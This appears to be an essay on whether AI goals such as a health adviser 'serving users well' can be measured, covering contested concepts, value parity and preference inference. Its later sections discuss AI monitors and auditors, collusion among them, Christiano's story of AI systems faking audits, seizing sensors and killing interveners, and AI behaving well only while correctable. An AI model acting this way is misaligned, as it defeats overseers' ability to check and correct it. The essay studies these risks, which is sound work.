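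Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated markets in which the traders were learning programs, each with its own information. The decision scoring rule gave the programs feedback they could use to learn to solve the problem of choosing the best action for each situation. Programs can learn over many rounds in a simulation, but a bet on national welfare may give one result in 20 years.

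Better traders wouldn't remove the bias towards the bull either. If good times really had a probability of 0.8 after adoption, a perfect forecaster would still value the adoption contract at 104, because that would be its average payout.

AI could also write the proposals. Hanson accepts that futarchy would favor policies that raise the error in the welfare measure as well as those that raise welfare. GDP, for instance, counts paid care for elderly people but not care by their families. A policy that moved people into care homes could raise GDP even if they and their families were worse off. An AI system could search thousands of proposals for ones like this, and accurate traders would approve them, since their contracts pay according to the welfare measure. Hanson answers that businesses face similar problems with performance measures and usually manage them. That may be less true when AI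 makes such flaws much easier to find.

### Choosing what to bet on

Hanson has a better answer to the worry about qualities that are hard to measure. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect the rest of their work, but traders' only task is to forecast the index. Random error that averages zero doesn't change their forecast, so a country could include even very noisy measures, such as ratings by several independent commissions of how beautiful its city centers are. But systematic bias would still affect decisions. If the commissions liked grand new buildings more than residents did, the markets would approve too many such buildings.

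Someone also has to decide how much beauty is worth compared with a longer life, and people may disagree about this even when they agree on every forecast. Hanson would have representatives start with a measure like GDP and debate changes to it by comparing the choices each definition would lead to. A second market could limit the harm from mistakes they notice only later, by vetoing any policy that traders expect to lower welfare as the country will define it a year later.

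Peter McCluskey suggested using markets to choose the definition of welfare too. Representatives would decide which kinds of hypothetical national outcomes to compare, and juries would later say which outcome they preferred in a random sample of the comparisons. Private groups would propose definitions, and the country would use the one that traders expected to match the juries' preferences most often. This might produce a much better measure than GDP, and AI could make it easy to test thousands of definitions. But the traders would be forecasting what jurors will say, so if the jurors forgot the families of people in care homes, the winning definition could leave them out too.

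## When does the difficulty lie in the concept rather than the observation?

Traders may be able to forecast which of two outcomes a jury will prefer, but the jurors may disagree with one another even when they agree on every fact. If competent, honest assessors would still disagree after learning everything relevant, including how each patient would have fared under every other treatment, more observation won't settle the matter.

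*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) illustrates the difference with two disputes about a painting. If people disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera, examining the paint could settle the dispute, because they agree on what those words mean. People who disagree about whether the painting is a work of art may know everything about the paint and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what a work of art is.

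The facts used in this test can't include the verdict itself, or the assessors would know by definition whether a patient was well served. The assessors also have to be answering the same question. If one takes "well served" to mean "lived as long as possible" and another takes it to mean "treated kindly", they may not really disagree.

Developers can't give a panel every relevant fact, but they can keep adding information and see whether its members disagree less. Suppose two doctors disagree about 30% of diagnoses after reading the health adviser's summaries, 12% after reading the full conversations and 4% after seeing all later test results. Most of their disagreement then came from missing information. If their disagreement about who was well served falls only from 30% to 24% and then to 22%, much of what remains probably has another source, though both doctors may still lack the same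 important fact, such as how much pain a patient was in. Agreement can also mislead if the doctors share a prejudice.

| Goal of the health adviser | Would fully informed assessors still disagree? |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis was correct | Rarely, and mostly about mild cases on the border between health and illness |
| The user is alive after ten years | No |
| The record is honest | Not about what the user typed, but sometimes about whether a shortened account is misleading |
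| The user was well served | Often, including about what should count as serving someone well |

### Vague boundaries

Some of these disagreements come from vagueness. Suppose some doctors call a blood pressure of 130 or more high, while others use a cutoff of 140. A reading of 150 is high by everyone's standard, and 135 is a borderline case. On a common philosophical account, each exact cutoff is a "sharpening" of the word "high", and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. A better monitor might show that the reading is 135.2, but it can't show whether 135.2 is high.

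This vagueness does little harm to measurement. The developers can pick a cutoff, or record the reading without using the word "high". In a book edited by Andersson and Herlitz, the philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that "good life" may be vague in the same way, so that any line drawn among similar lives is arbitrary. She considers it a different problem to compare two lives that are good in very different ways, because drawing a line doesn't help.

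### Concepts that people keep contesting

Gallie argues that some disputes are genuine and reasonable even though no argument can resolve them. He imagines a sport like skittles in which the champions are whichever team plays best, with no points or official judges to decide which team that is. One team's supporters care most about the speed of the bowling, and others care most about direction, swerve or spin. Every bowler needs some of each, so all the supporters can point to real merits in their team's play, but none can prove that their ranking of these qualities is right. A better camera could measure the speed of every ball, but it wouldn't show how much speed matters compared with the other qualities.

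Gallie calls a concept like "the champions" essentially contested. Such a concept meets seven conditions:

1. It credits someone with a valuable achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
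6. All sides accept the authority of an original example, which may be a whole tradition.
7. Their continuing competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what they all admire in that example.

Democracy is one of Gallie's real examples. Some people think it is mainly the power to vote governments out, while others think it is mainly equal access to office or active participation in politics. "Good care" seems to meet most of Gallie's conditions as well. Longer life, comfort and informed choice all matter, and thoughtful doctors and patients rank them differently.

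Gallie considers the objection that such disputes are just confusion. Perhaps one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they only seem to disagree because both call their goal "playing best". He answers that the teams are competing for the same thing if they developed their styles from an example that they all still accept. Even if the objection were right, and the adviser's developers could score "longer life" and "informed choice" as separate concepts, they would still have to combine the scores into one reward.

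The seventh condition is a reason to be careful about imposing an official definition. In Gallie's story, the fast bowlers became so good partly because they wanted to win over supporters of the other teams. Under an official points system, they might bowl for points instead, and people might stop asking what good bowling is. Gallie admits that the competition can also do too much harm, for example by dividing a society into hostile camps.

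### The weight that observation can't supply

Suppose care A scores 8 on informed choice and 4 on health, and care B scores 5 and 6. If informed choice gets a weight of w and health gets the rest, the totals are

A: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

B: 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w.

A ranks higher only if w is more than 0.4.

Better measurement helps with part of this problem. If the developers knew only that A's health score was between 3 and 5, the critical weight could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5. Once they know that the score is 4, the critical weight is exactly 0.4. But even if they observed both kinds of care perfectly, they wouldn't know whether informed choice deserves a weight above 0.4. This difficulty remains even though the overall score already includes both qualities.

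Using the patient's own weighting resolves the conceptual difficulty only in some cases. If the eighty-year-old woman who declined cancer treatment had a firm view of what mattered to her, and everyone agreed that her view should decide, then whether she was well served would be merely hard to measure. But many people have no settled view before they fall ill, and assessors may disagree about whether a preference formed in fear should count.

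### Better, worse, equal or on a par

Suppose the woman is choosing between two comfortable years without treatment and four hard years with it, and neither seems better to her. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses the small-improvement argument to show that the options may still not be equally good. If they were exactly equal, adding one comfortable week to the two years would make declining treatment the better choice. If she still doesn't find declining better with the extra week, the original options weren't equal.

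Two comfortable years and four hard years might simply be incomparable, but Chang offers a "chaining" argument against this. Two comfortable days are clearly worse than four hard years. If we lengthen the comfortable time one day at a time until it reaches two years, it seems unlikely that any single extra day could make the options incomparable, so they should still be comparable at the end. Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par".

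This matters for training because a reward is a number, which can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another number. If both options get the same reward, adding the extra week raises the reward for declining treatment, so training will favor declining. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz, 2009) notes that when two things are neither equal nor ranked, numbers can't describe even their order. *Parity, interval value, and choice*, another paper by Chang, includes a mathematical proof that giving each option a range of scores can't represent parity either.

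John Broome thinks that vagueness explains all these cases. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), he asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, and thinks there is no determinate answer. We can apply his account to care A and care B by treating each reasonable weight as one way of making "better care" precise. If the reasonable weights run from 0.3 to 0.6, A is better on some of them and B on others, so neither is definitely better. Raising A's health score from 4 to 4.1 lowers the critical weight only from 0.40 to about 0.39, which is still within the range, so the improved version of A isn't definitely better than B either. Vagueness can therefore produce the small-improvement result without a fourth relation.

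Broome used to argue more formally, from what he called the collapsing principle. According to this principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is unsettled whether Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. In his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, he accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson. When Elson plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that could only be true if France were definitely large. Broome considers the example highly contrived and thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, but he now rests his view mainly on other arguments.

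Chang's main objection, in the same book, is that a decision can settle a vague question but not a hard one. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the matter by choosing a definition. But declaring that investment banking is a better career than interior design doesn't settle which is better. Similarly, a committee could set the weight on informed choice at 0.45, which would give the developers a number to train on but leave open which care is better.

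The two philosophers also disagree about changes of mind. Suppose the adviser recommends on Monday that a patient decline an operation at an excellent hospital, and on Tuesday that she have the same operation at a worse one, when neither operation is definitely better or worse than declining. On every sharpening, either the first operation was better than declining or declining was better than the second. So Broome concludes that one of the recommendations was wrong, although there may be no answer to which. Chang thinks people can rationally change direction in such cases, even if they lose something by it. Developers who penalized every reversal of this kind would be adopting Broome's view, perhaps without noticing.

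Broome's account seems simpler, but he has no easy answer to Chang's point about decisions. Both accounts raise the same problem for the optimistic argument, since neither philosopher thinks more observation would reveal which option is better.

### Measures without a criterion

Sometimes there is no agreed standard for checking a measure, even though the thing it measures is real and definite. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association had to specify what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain that the committee had to distinguish predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. Predictive and concurrent validity rely on an independent criterion. Researchers give people the test, measure the criterion in the same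 people and calculate the correlation. Developers could check an AI judge's diagnoses against biopsies in this way. Content validity concerns whether a test covers the right material.

The fourth type, construct validity, is for qualities such as anxiety that have no such criterion. Cronbach and Meehl's solution was a "nomological network" ("nomological" means "lawful", according to Trochim's *The Nomological Network*). The network is a set of expected relationships between the quality, other qualities and things researchers can observe. If the measure fits these relationships, that is evidence that it measures what it should.

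For example, the developers might want to measure how well a patient understood her choice. If the measure is valid, her score should rise after a clear explanation, predict whether she can explain the choice to a friend a week later, and have little to do with how polite she is. AI could test hundreds of such predictions on millions of conversations, which would make many more goals measurable. But this method has been available since 1955, and Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use it as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the construct validity of many popular measures is still unknown.

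Construct validity also doesn't settle disputes over how to weight the parts of a concept. One measure of good care might give most weight to health, and another to informed choice. Both could behave exactly as their networks predict, which would show that each measures something real, but not which one measures good care.

### Could AI find the weight by studying people?

An optimist might reply that the right weight is a fact about the patient, and that a capable AI could infer from her behavior what she wants, or predict what she would conclude after careful thought.

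Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone isn't enough. They describe a person with two parts: a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her behavior is then

π = p(R).

Even if the AI could predict everything the woman would do in any situation, and so knew π perfectly, many different pairs of p and R would produce the same π. She may have declined treatment because she values comfort and chose well, or she may value a long life and have been too frightened to pursue it. She might even want the opposite of everything she seems to want and always act against her own wishes.

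Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit the evidence equally well, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds very little to the program, so the absurd theory is about as simple as the sensible one. An even simpler theory is that she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. If the AI can't rule out any of these theories, then whatever it does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some possible set of wants.

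Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions, which nobody can deduce from observations alone. "People choose badly when they panic" might be one. They add that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions. An AI could learn them, which makes the practical problem less severe than the theorem suggests. But people may lack shared assumptions in just the cases where assessors disagree. For instance, some people would regard fear of a painful treatment as a bias, while others would consider it a good reason to refuse.

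### What would she conclude on reflection?

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. This view explains how people can be wrong about their own values. For example, someone may care passionately about a cause but would stop if she realized she only wanted to impress a friend. Carlsmith had leaned towards this view but came to doubt that it provides a single authoritative standard.

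Full information would correct the woman's factual mistakes, but she could know exactly what both futures would be like and still be torn between them. Her conclusion might also depend on the order in which she learned things. Suppose she would give informed choice a weight of 0.3 if she first read stories of people glad to have had treatment, and 0.5 if she first met people who regretted it. The first weight favors care B and the second favors care A. An AI could forecast both weights perfectly, but the forecasts wouldn't show which order she should follow.

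Carlsmith makes a similar point with the example of a novel that contains no false statements but turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that the novel would make her an egoist too can still wonder whether the change would be an insight or a kind of brainwashing.

There seem to be three ways to choose the right process of reflection, and Carlsmith finds problems with all of them. We could look for a process that is best regardless of what the person thinks, but requirements such as empathy or calm already reflect particular values. We could use the process she prefers now, but she may be torn about that too, or mistaken. Or we could use the process her idealized self would prefer, but this is circular, since a brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing. Adding more reflection doesn't obviously help, because even if ten copies of her thought for a thousand years,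 someone could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies.

Carlsmith also gives the best reply to these worries, which is that most reasonable processes may lead to similar conclusions. Even if they don't, they may agree on a lot. Hardly any of Carlsmith's idealized selves, for example, would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. One reader suggested idealizing in small steps, each of which approves the next, and using the result as a guide to what is good rather than a definition of it. Carlsmith thought this was reasonable. Such a guide would probably help the woman, because almost any sensible process would treat her pain, correct her misunderstandings and give her time to think, but it is less likely to determine whether w should be 0.35 or 0.45.

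Measuring what someone values can also change it. Chang thinks people can create new reasons for themselves by committing to something. Broome illustrates this with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces. By committing himself to his mother, he might make staying with her more valuable. Similarly, if the adviser asks a patient how much she values her independence, she may decide only then that she values it a great deal. If so, an earlier measurement couldn't have found this answer, and a different question might have led to a different answer.

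### Wishes about things that may not exist

Another obstacle is that people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, such as trees and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear (Wentworth, 2020, *The Pointers Problem*). Someone can want a stranger to be happy even if she will never meet him or find out how he is. Her behavior won't show this if nothing she does affects him. She wants him to actually be happy, so it wouldn't be enough for an AI to convince her that he is. But if she wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her.

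Suppose a patient wants the adviser to restore the balance of her four humors, the fluids that doctors once thought controlled health. No instrument can measure this balance, because it doesn't exist. The adviser could persuade her that her humors are balanced, but that isn't what she asked for. It could instead work out what she would want if she understood modern medicine, but then it would have to decide what this better-informed version of her would be like.

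Wentworth thinks many concepts correspond to something in the world. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that trees form a pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like. The same is true of infections and heart attacks, so the problem hardly affects much of the adviser's work. It may be more serious for a wish for "a natural death", a concept that might not match anything in a more accurate picture of the body.

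### How much stays measurable

People who disagree about weights can still agree on many comparisons. Suppose a new kind of care, C, scores 8 on informed choice and 5 on health. C is better than A whatever the weight, and better than B whenever informed choice gets a weight above 0.25. If the reasonable weights run from 0.3 to 0.6, C is the best of the three under all of them, although A and B remain unranked. A ranking that orders some pairs and leaves others open is called a partial order. The developers could train the adviser only on comparisons that hold for every reasonable weight. AI could also look for more options like C, so that no one has to choose between A and B.

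A rough calculation suggests how many pairs this would leave unranked. Suppose the differences between two kinds of care in informed choice and in health are independent and follow the same normal distribution. If the reasonable weights run from 0.3 to 0.6, about 18% of pairs are unranked. If every weight from 0 to 1 is reasonable, 50% are. With ten independent qualities and no limit on the weights, only 1 pair in 512 is ranked, because one option has to be better on all ten. The share of unranked pairs therefore depends heavily on which weights count as reasonable, and people may disagree about that too.

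Still, these results make the optimistic argument stronger than it first seems. "Well served" is partly measurable, because an adviser that overlooks a heart attack serves the user badly on any reasonable weighting. Only some comparisons lack a definite answer, and the adviser could leave those to the patient. If it doesn't, something else will decide them, such as price. If A is cheaper than B, the company could have the adviser recommend A every time, and no assessor could show that any of those recommendations was wrong.

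## Who can tell whether the measuring system still works?

Suppose the developers train the health adviser only on questions that have a definite answer. AI judges score the adviser's answers, AI auditors compare its records with later hospital admissions, and other AI systems watch the auditors. At some point nobody can follow the whole measuring system, and the developers can't tell from its reports whether it still measures what they want.

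Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how such a process could end in disaster. It is probably the strongest version of the proxy objection, because the people in the story notice their mistakes and keep improving their measures for years.

### Christiano's second story

AI systems design and run factories, manage investments and prepare for wars. People no longer understand a factory design well enough to judge it, so they train AI on results, such as profits, popular products and cities that stay safe in war games. Some of the systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results with no real revenue behind them. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications make everything look fine.

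These problems are easy to fix. People penalize an AI system heavily if they later discover fraud, correct the figures from bad audits and check on cities by satellite. They audit the auditors, put cameras in their offices and back up each camera with a hundred others. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year.

In one scenario, life gets better on every measure people have, but AI systems build the sensors and investigate one another. People understand little about the protections except that nobody is dying, and a country that stopped to learn more would fall behind militarily. At first, AI watchdogs explain real dangers in terms people understand, but eventually people can't tell real warnings from false ones. Some auditors never report a problem, while those trained to be more skeptical always report one but can't demonstrate it. Finally, AI systems seize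 the sensors and data centers, replace the training data with data that always shows good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and no report shows that any of this happened.

Each system looks for actions whose results people will approve of later, and controlling what people see eventually becomes the best way to get that approval. The systems don't need to conspire for this to happen. One reader remarked that the story would read about the same if "AI" were replaced with "complex financial product".

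### Learning to detect something new

The story's key premise is that any new sensor has to "optimize some metric we can already measure". Real improvement depends on people who can recognize a good idea for a sensor or tell a true warning from a false one, and by the end of the story these people are hopelessly slow.

The premise still allows progress. When an existing measure is slow and expensive, AI can learn to match it quickly and cheaply. Suppose specialists examine 10,000 of the adviser's users and find 200 with a serious illness that the adviser missed. The developers can train a monitor to identify those 200 from users' records and then run it on everyone. They can check the monitor against the next 10,000 examinations without understanding how it works. But training doesn't reward the monitor for detecting a harm that the examinations never look for. If the adviser also makes users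 trust its recommendations too much, generations of better monitors could fail to detect that.

Someone has to think of that danger first, and AI watchdogs could help. Suppose 1% of the dangers that a watchdog considers are real. A watchdog trained to alarm people might raise the alarm for 95% of the real dangers and 90% of the imaginary ones. The chance that an alarm is real is then

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 1.1%,

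so it tells people almost nothing. Now suppose a watchdog gets credit only for warnings that come with a test people can carry out, and that the tests confirm 60% of the real dangers and 1% of the imaginary ones. A confirmed warning is then real about 38% of the time, which easily justifies an investigation. Axiom's agents provided something similar when they found problems in published proofs that mathematicians could check for themselves.

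Christiano's premise is most convincing for dangers that people couldn't confirm even with help. A reader asked why no AI inspector would earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano replied that people would learn of the plan if they could understand the demonstration. The story therefore works only if the plan doesn't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every problem with it. For example, the plan might depend on interactions between computer systems that people don't understand and can't afford to test.

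### Reasons to expect a better outcome

Christiano didn't present the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse than he expected, each to a degree he placed at about the 10th to 20th percentile. The story also takes place over roughly three years. He thought the situation would be much less frightening if the changes came far more slowly, because people would have time to solve the problems.

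In the discussion of the 2019 post, Christiano considered success the more likely outcome and gave a specific reason for optimism about sensors. Most plausible ways to corrupt them pass through intermediate stages that leave hints, and a weaker AI could recognize those hints and give a low reward. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late.

Suppose an AI needs ten steps to falsify a hospital's data, and a monitor has a 20% chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, the AI has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of escaping notice, so even a mediocre monitor would catch most attempts. It would catch far fewer if the AI could predict which steps the monitor would notice and plan around them.

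The monitor may also be as capable as the system it watches. Christiano argued that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. An attacker who drafts many messages and picks the most misleading one has to predict the effect of each, and an equally capable defender can make the same predictions. This is a good argument if the defender has the same information and is trustworthy.

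It is less clear whether training produces trustworthy systems. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) considers an AI that disables a server and gets a low reward for it. The AI might learn not to do such things, or it might learn to prevent anyone from giving it a low reward for them. Both policies avoid the low reward, and Christiano couldn't say which one training would produce. He puts the chance of such failures at tens of percent and predicts that, if the problem is real, experiments will probably give clear evidence of it in advance.

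### Checking each system with the one before

Many optimists hope to extend trust one step at a time through recursive oversight. People start with an AI system weak enough for them to check. They use many copies of it to check a slightly stronger system, then use that system to check the next.

Iterated amplification, a method Christiano proposed, uses similar steps to build the stronger systems. A person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones and giving these to copies of the current assistant. If the hard question is whether the adviser looked after a patient properly for a year, there might be 200 easier ones, such as whether a particular dose was safe or whether a record left out a symptom. Developers then train the next assistant to produce the combined answer directly. If the first assistant is trustworthy, and each trustworthy assistant can help people make sure that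 the next, slightly better one is trustworthy too, then by induction they all are, and nobody has to check the last one unaided.

Small errors can add up, however. Let p be the chance that a sound system approves a flawed successor, and suppose that every system after a flawed one is flawed too. After n steps, the sequence is still sound with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, the chance that no step fails is 82% after 20 steps and 37% after 100. But if checking improves fast enough to halve p at every step, the total chance of failure is less than 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%, however many steps there are. So the number of steps matters less than whether checking improves faster than the systems become harder to check.

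People may also be able to repair flaws later. If they discover and fix a flawed sequence with probability r at each step, in the long run it is flawed a fraction p/(p + r) of the time. With p = 1% and r = 20%, that is about 5%. If nothing can reveal an old flaw, r is zero and the sequence eventually becomes flawed and stays flawed.

### Shared blind spots and collusion

Adding auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three AI auditors misses 10% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. But if half of the errors each one misses are errors that none of them can detect, the three together miss about 5%, and a hundred such auditors would still miss about 5%. Auditors are likely to miss the same errors if they learned from similar data or from one another. A small policy has learned tricks in training that also fooled a judge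 it hadn't trained against.

A checker's strength relative to the model it checks may matter too. In an experiment in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one model reviewed another's actions and had to flag when the other was pursuing a second task alongside the assigned one. Detection accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. This is less encouraging than Wang's finding that a judge's own skill mattered more than its lead over the model it judged, although looking for a second task is different from marking arithmetic.

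Collusion is a more serious problem, because the checkers might see a fault and not report it. Christiano expects AI to do most of the monitoring of other AI, even in good futures. One misbehaving system is then not much of a threat, because the others will oppose it or report it. The danger is that many systems have the same flaw. Christiano compares this to a revolt, which may make sense to join only once enough others have. A shock such as a war could set off such a revolt by making it harder for people to notice problems and respond.

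The reward needed to get auditors to report a fault depends on how alike they are. Suppose ten auditors notice a fault, and each gains 10 points if nobody reports it and nothing if another auditor does. If each of the others stays silent with probability 0.9, silence is worth 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.9 points on average, so a reward of 4 for reporting is enough. But if the auditors are copies of one model, each may correctly expect the others to do whatever it does. Silence is then worth the full 10 points, so the reward has to exceed 10. People also have to be able to confirm the reports, or they will reward false ones.

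### Evaluators in 2026

The evidence so far is much milder than Christiano's story, but independent evaluators already have trouble measuring new models. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly reached the limit of what the test could measure. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person.

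By November, METR had added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment and colleagues still concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. In METR's original results, according to Newsroom America, horizons doubled about every four months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers

4 × log₂(66/5.3) ≈ 15 months

of progress.

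The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual variation between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time too, and an outsider can't test this without more of METR's data. AI wrote practically all the code for this reanalysis, so the outside check also depended partly on AI.

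Open-ended work is harder to score. METR's staff had to rate the AI-designed evaluations themselves, and they considered none useful. People could still recognize poor work in that case, but they can't rate everything by hand, and AI can't simply take over the rating while it scores arguments less well than people do.

Assessing whether a model is safe is harder still. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It acknowledges that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

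METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. This gives the optimistic argument little support, because limited capability will stop being a reason for reassurance as AI improves.

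METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR's access didn't remove all the uncertainty, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for Anthropic's researchers.

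Outside reviewers still reached some conclusions of their own. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

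Even preparing for an outside review can expose a mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The AI agent that ran the search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed these in August while assembling material for METR's review, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had flagged. This scan found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

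That result is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A scan that missed a third of such incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20.

### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that regulators should examine the tests as carefully as the AI systems. Their example is the Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990 with a mirror whose shape was wrong by just over two microns. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing instruments were miscalibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check.

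Gasser and colleagues recommend using separate measures instead of one overall score, using evaluators with different incentives, and retiring every major test on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. Warning signs include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, test questions in the training data, and better scores without better real-world results. They also want institutions to study why a test failed before replacing it. A regulator of credit-scoring AI, for example, might find that a model had switched to using zip codes or shopping habits that the fairness audits didn't cover.

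These proposals are sensible, but Gasser and colleagues go too far in saying that all measures decay under enough optimization. Lean's kernel stayed reliable while dozens of agents searched for proofs it would accept. A harder problem is that comparing test scores with real results requires a trustworthy measure of the results. Hubble's flaw was obvious because its pictures were blurred, but the corrupted cameras in Christiano's story would produce sharp pictures of a healthy world.

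### Evidence from outside the chain

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* explains why good results can be ambiguous. If auditors catch fewer deceptions by an AI system after a change in its training, the system may have become more honest, better at deception, or better at judging when auditors would catch it. Similarly, the cyclist Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals failed drug tests, but he turned out to have an unusually sophisticated doping program.

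Suppose auditors used to find 100 falsified medical records a month and now find 20. The true number may have fallen from 200 to 40, with the auditors still catching half, or it may still be 200, with the auditors now catching a tenth. The auditors can't tell which from their own counts.

An independent body could test whether auditors still catch falsified records by planting 60 of them. If the auditors catch all 60, they probably miss fewer than 5% of records like these, since auditors who missed 5% would catch all 60 only about 4.6% of the time. If they catch just six, the drop in their counts is not evidence of greater honesty. This method can't test for kinds of falsification that nobody has thought of, and an AI auditor might learn to recognize which records were planted.

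Comparing two separate searches can help estimate how many faults both missed. If one auditor finds 40 falsified records and another finds 30, with 20 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 30/20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 remain. The estimate is too low if both auditors tend to miss the same kinds of records, so the second auditor should be as different from the first as possible, such as another company's model or a person working from paper records.

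People can also check the results themselves. Suppose the adviser's monitors indicate that it has missed a serious illness in 2% of users, but independent doctors examine 1,000 users chosen at random and find that it missed one in 5%. The gap is larger than the margin of error, which is about 1.4 percentage points, so something is wrong with the monitors. The number of examinations needed doesn't grow with the number of users or the complexity of the AI. People can therefore test a measuring system they no longer understand, which is a strong reply to Christiano's story. But they have to protect the check. The company shouldn't choose the doctors, the adviser shouldn't be able to predict which users they will examine, and the equipment shouldn't depend on the same AI.

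Information about how developers built a system can also help. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. This evidence doesn't come from the model, so the model can't easily fake it, but it depends on the developer's honesty. An inspector with access to the training records could confirm the developer's answers.

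Random checks work poorly for rare disasters. If something terrible happens to one user in a million, a sample of 1,000 users has about a 0.1% chance of including a case. The checks also work only if people can recognize what they find. In Christiano's story, people take a factory apart and still can't tell what its machines are for.

Karnofsky uses the example of King Lear, whose daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom, to describe a further limit. An AI system might behave well as long as people can correct it and badly once they can't. Doctors could examine users every year and find nothing wrong, because people would still be in control at each examination.
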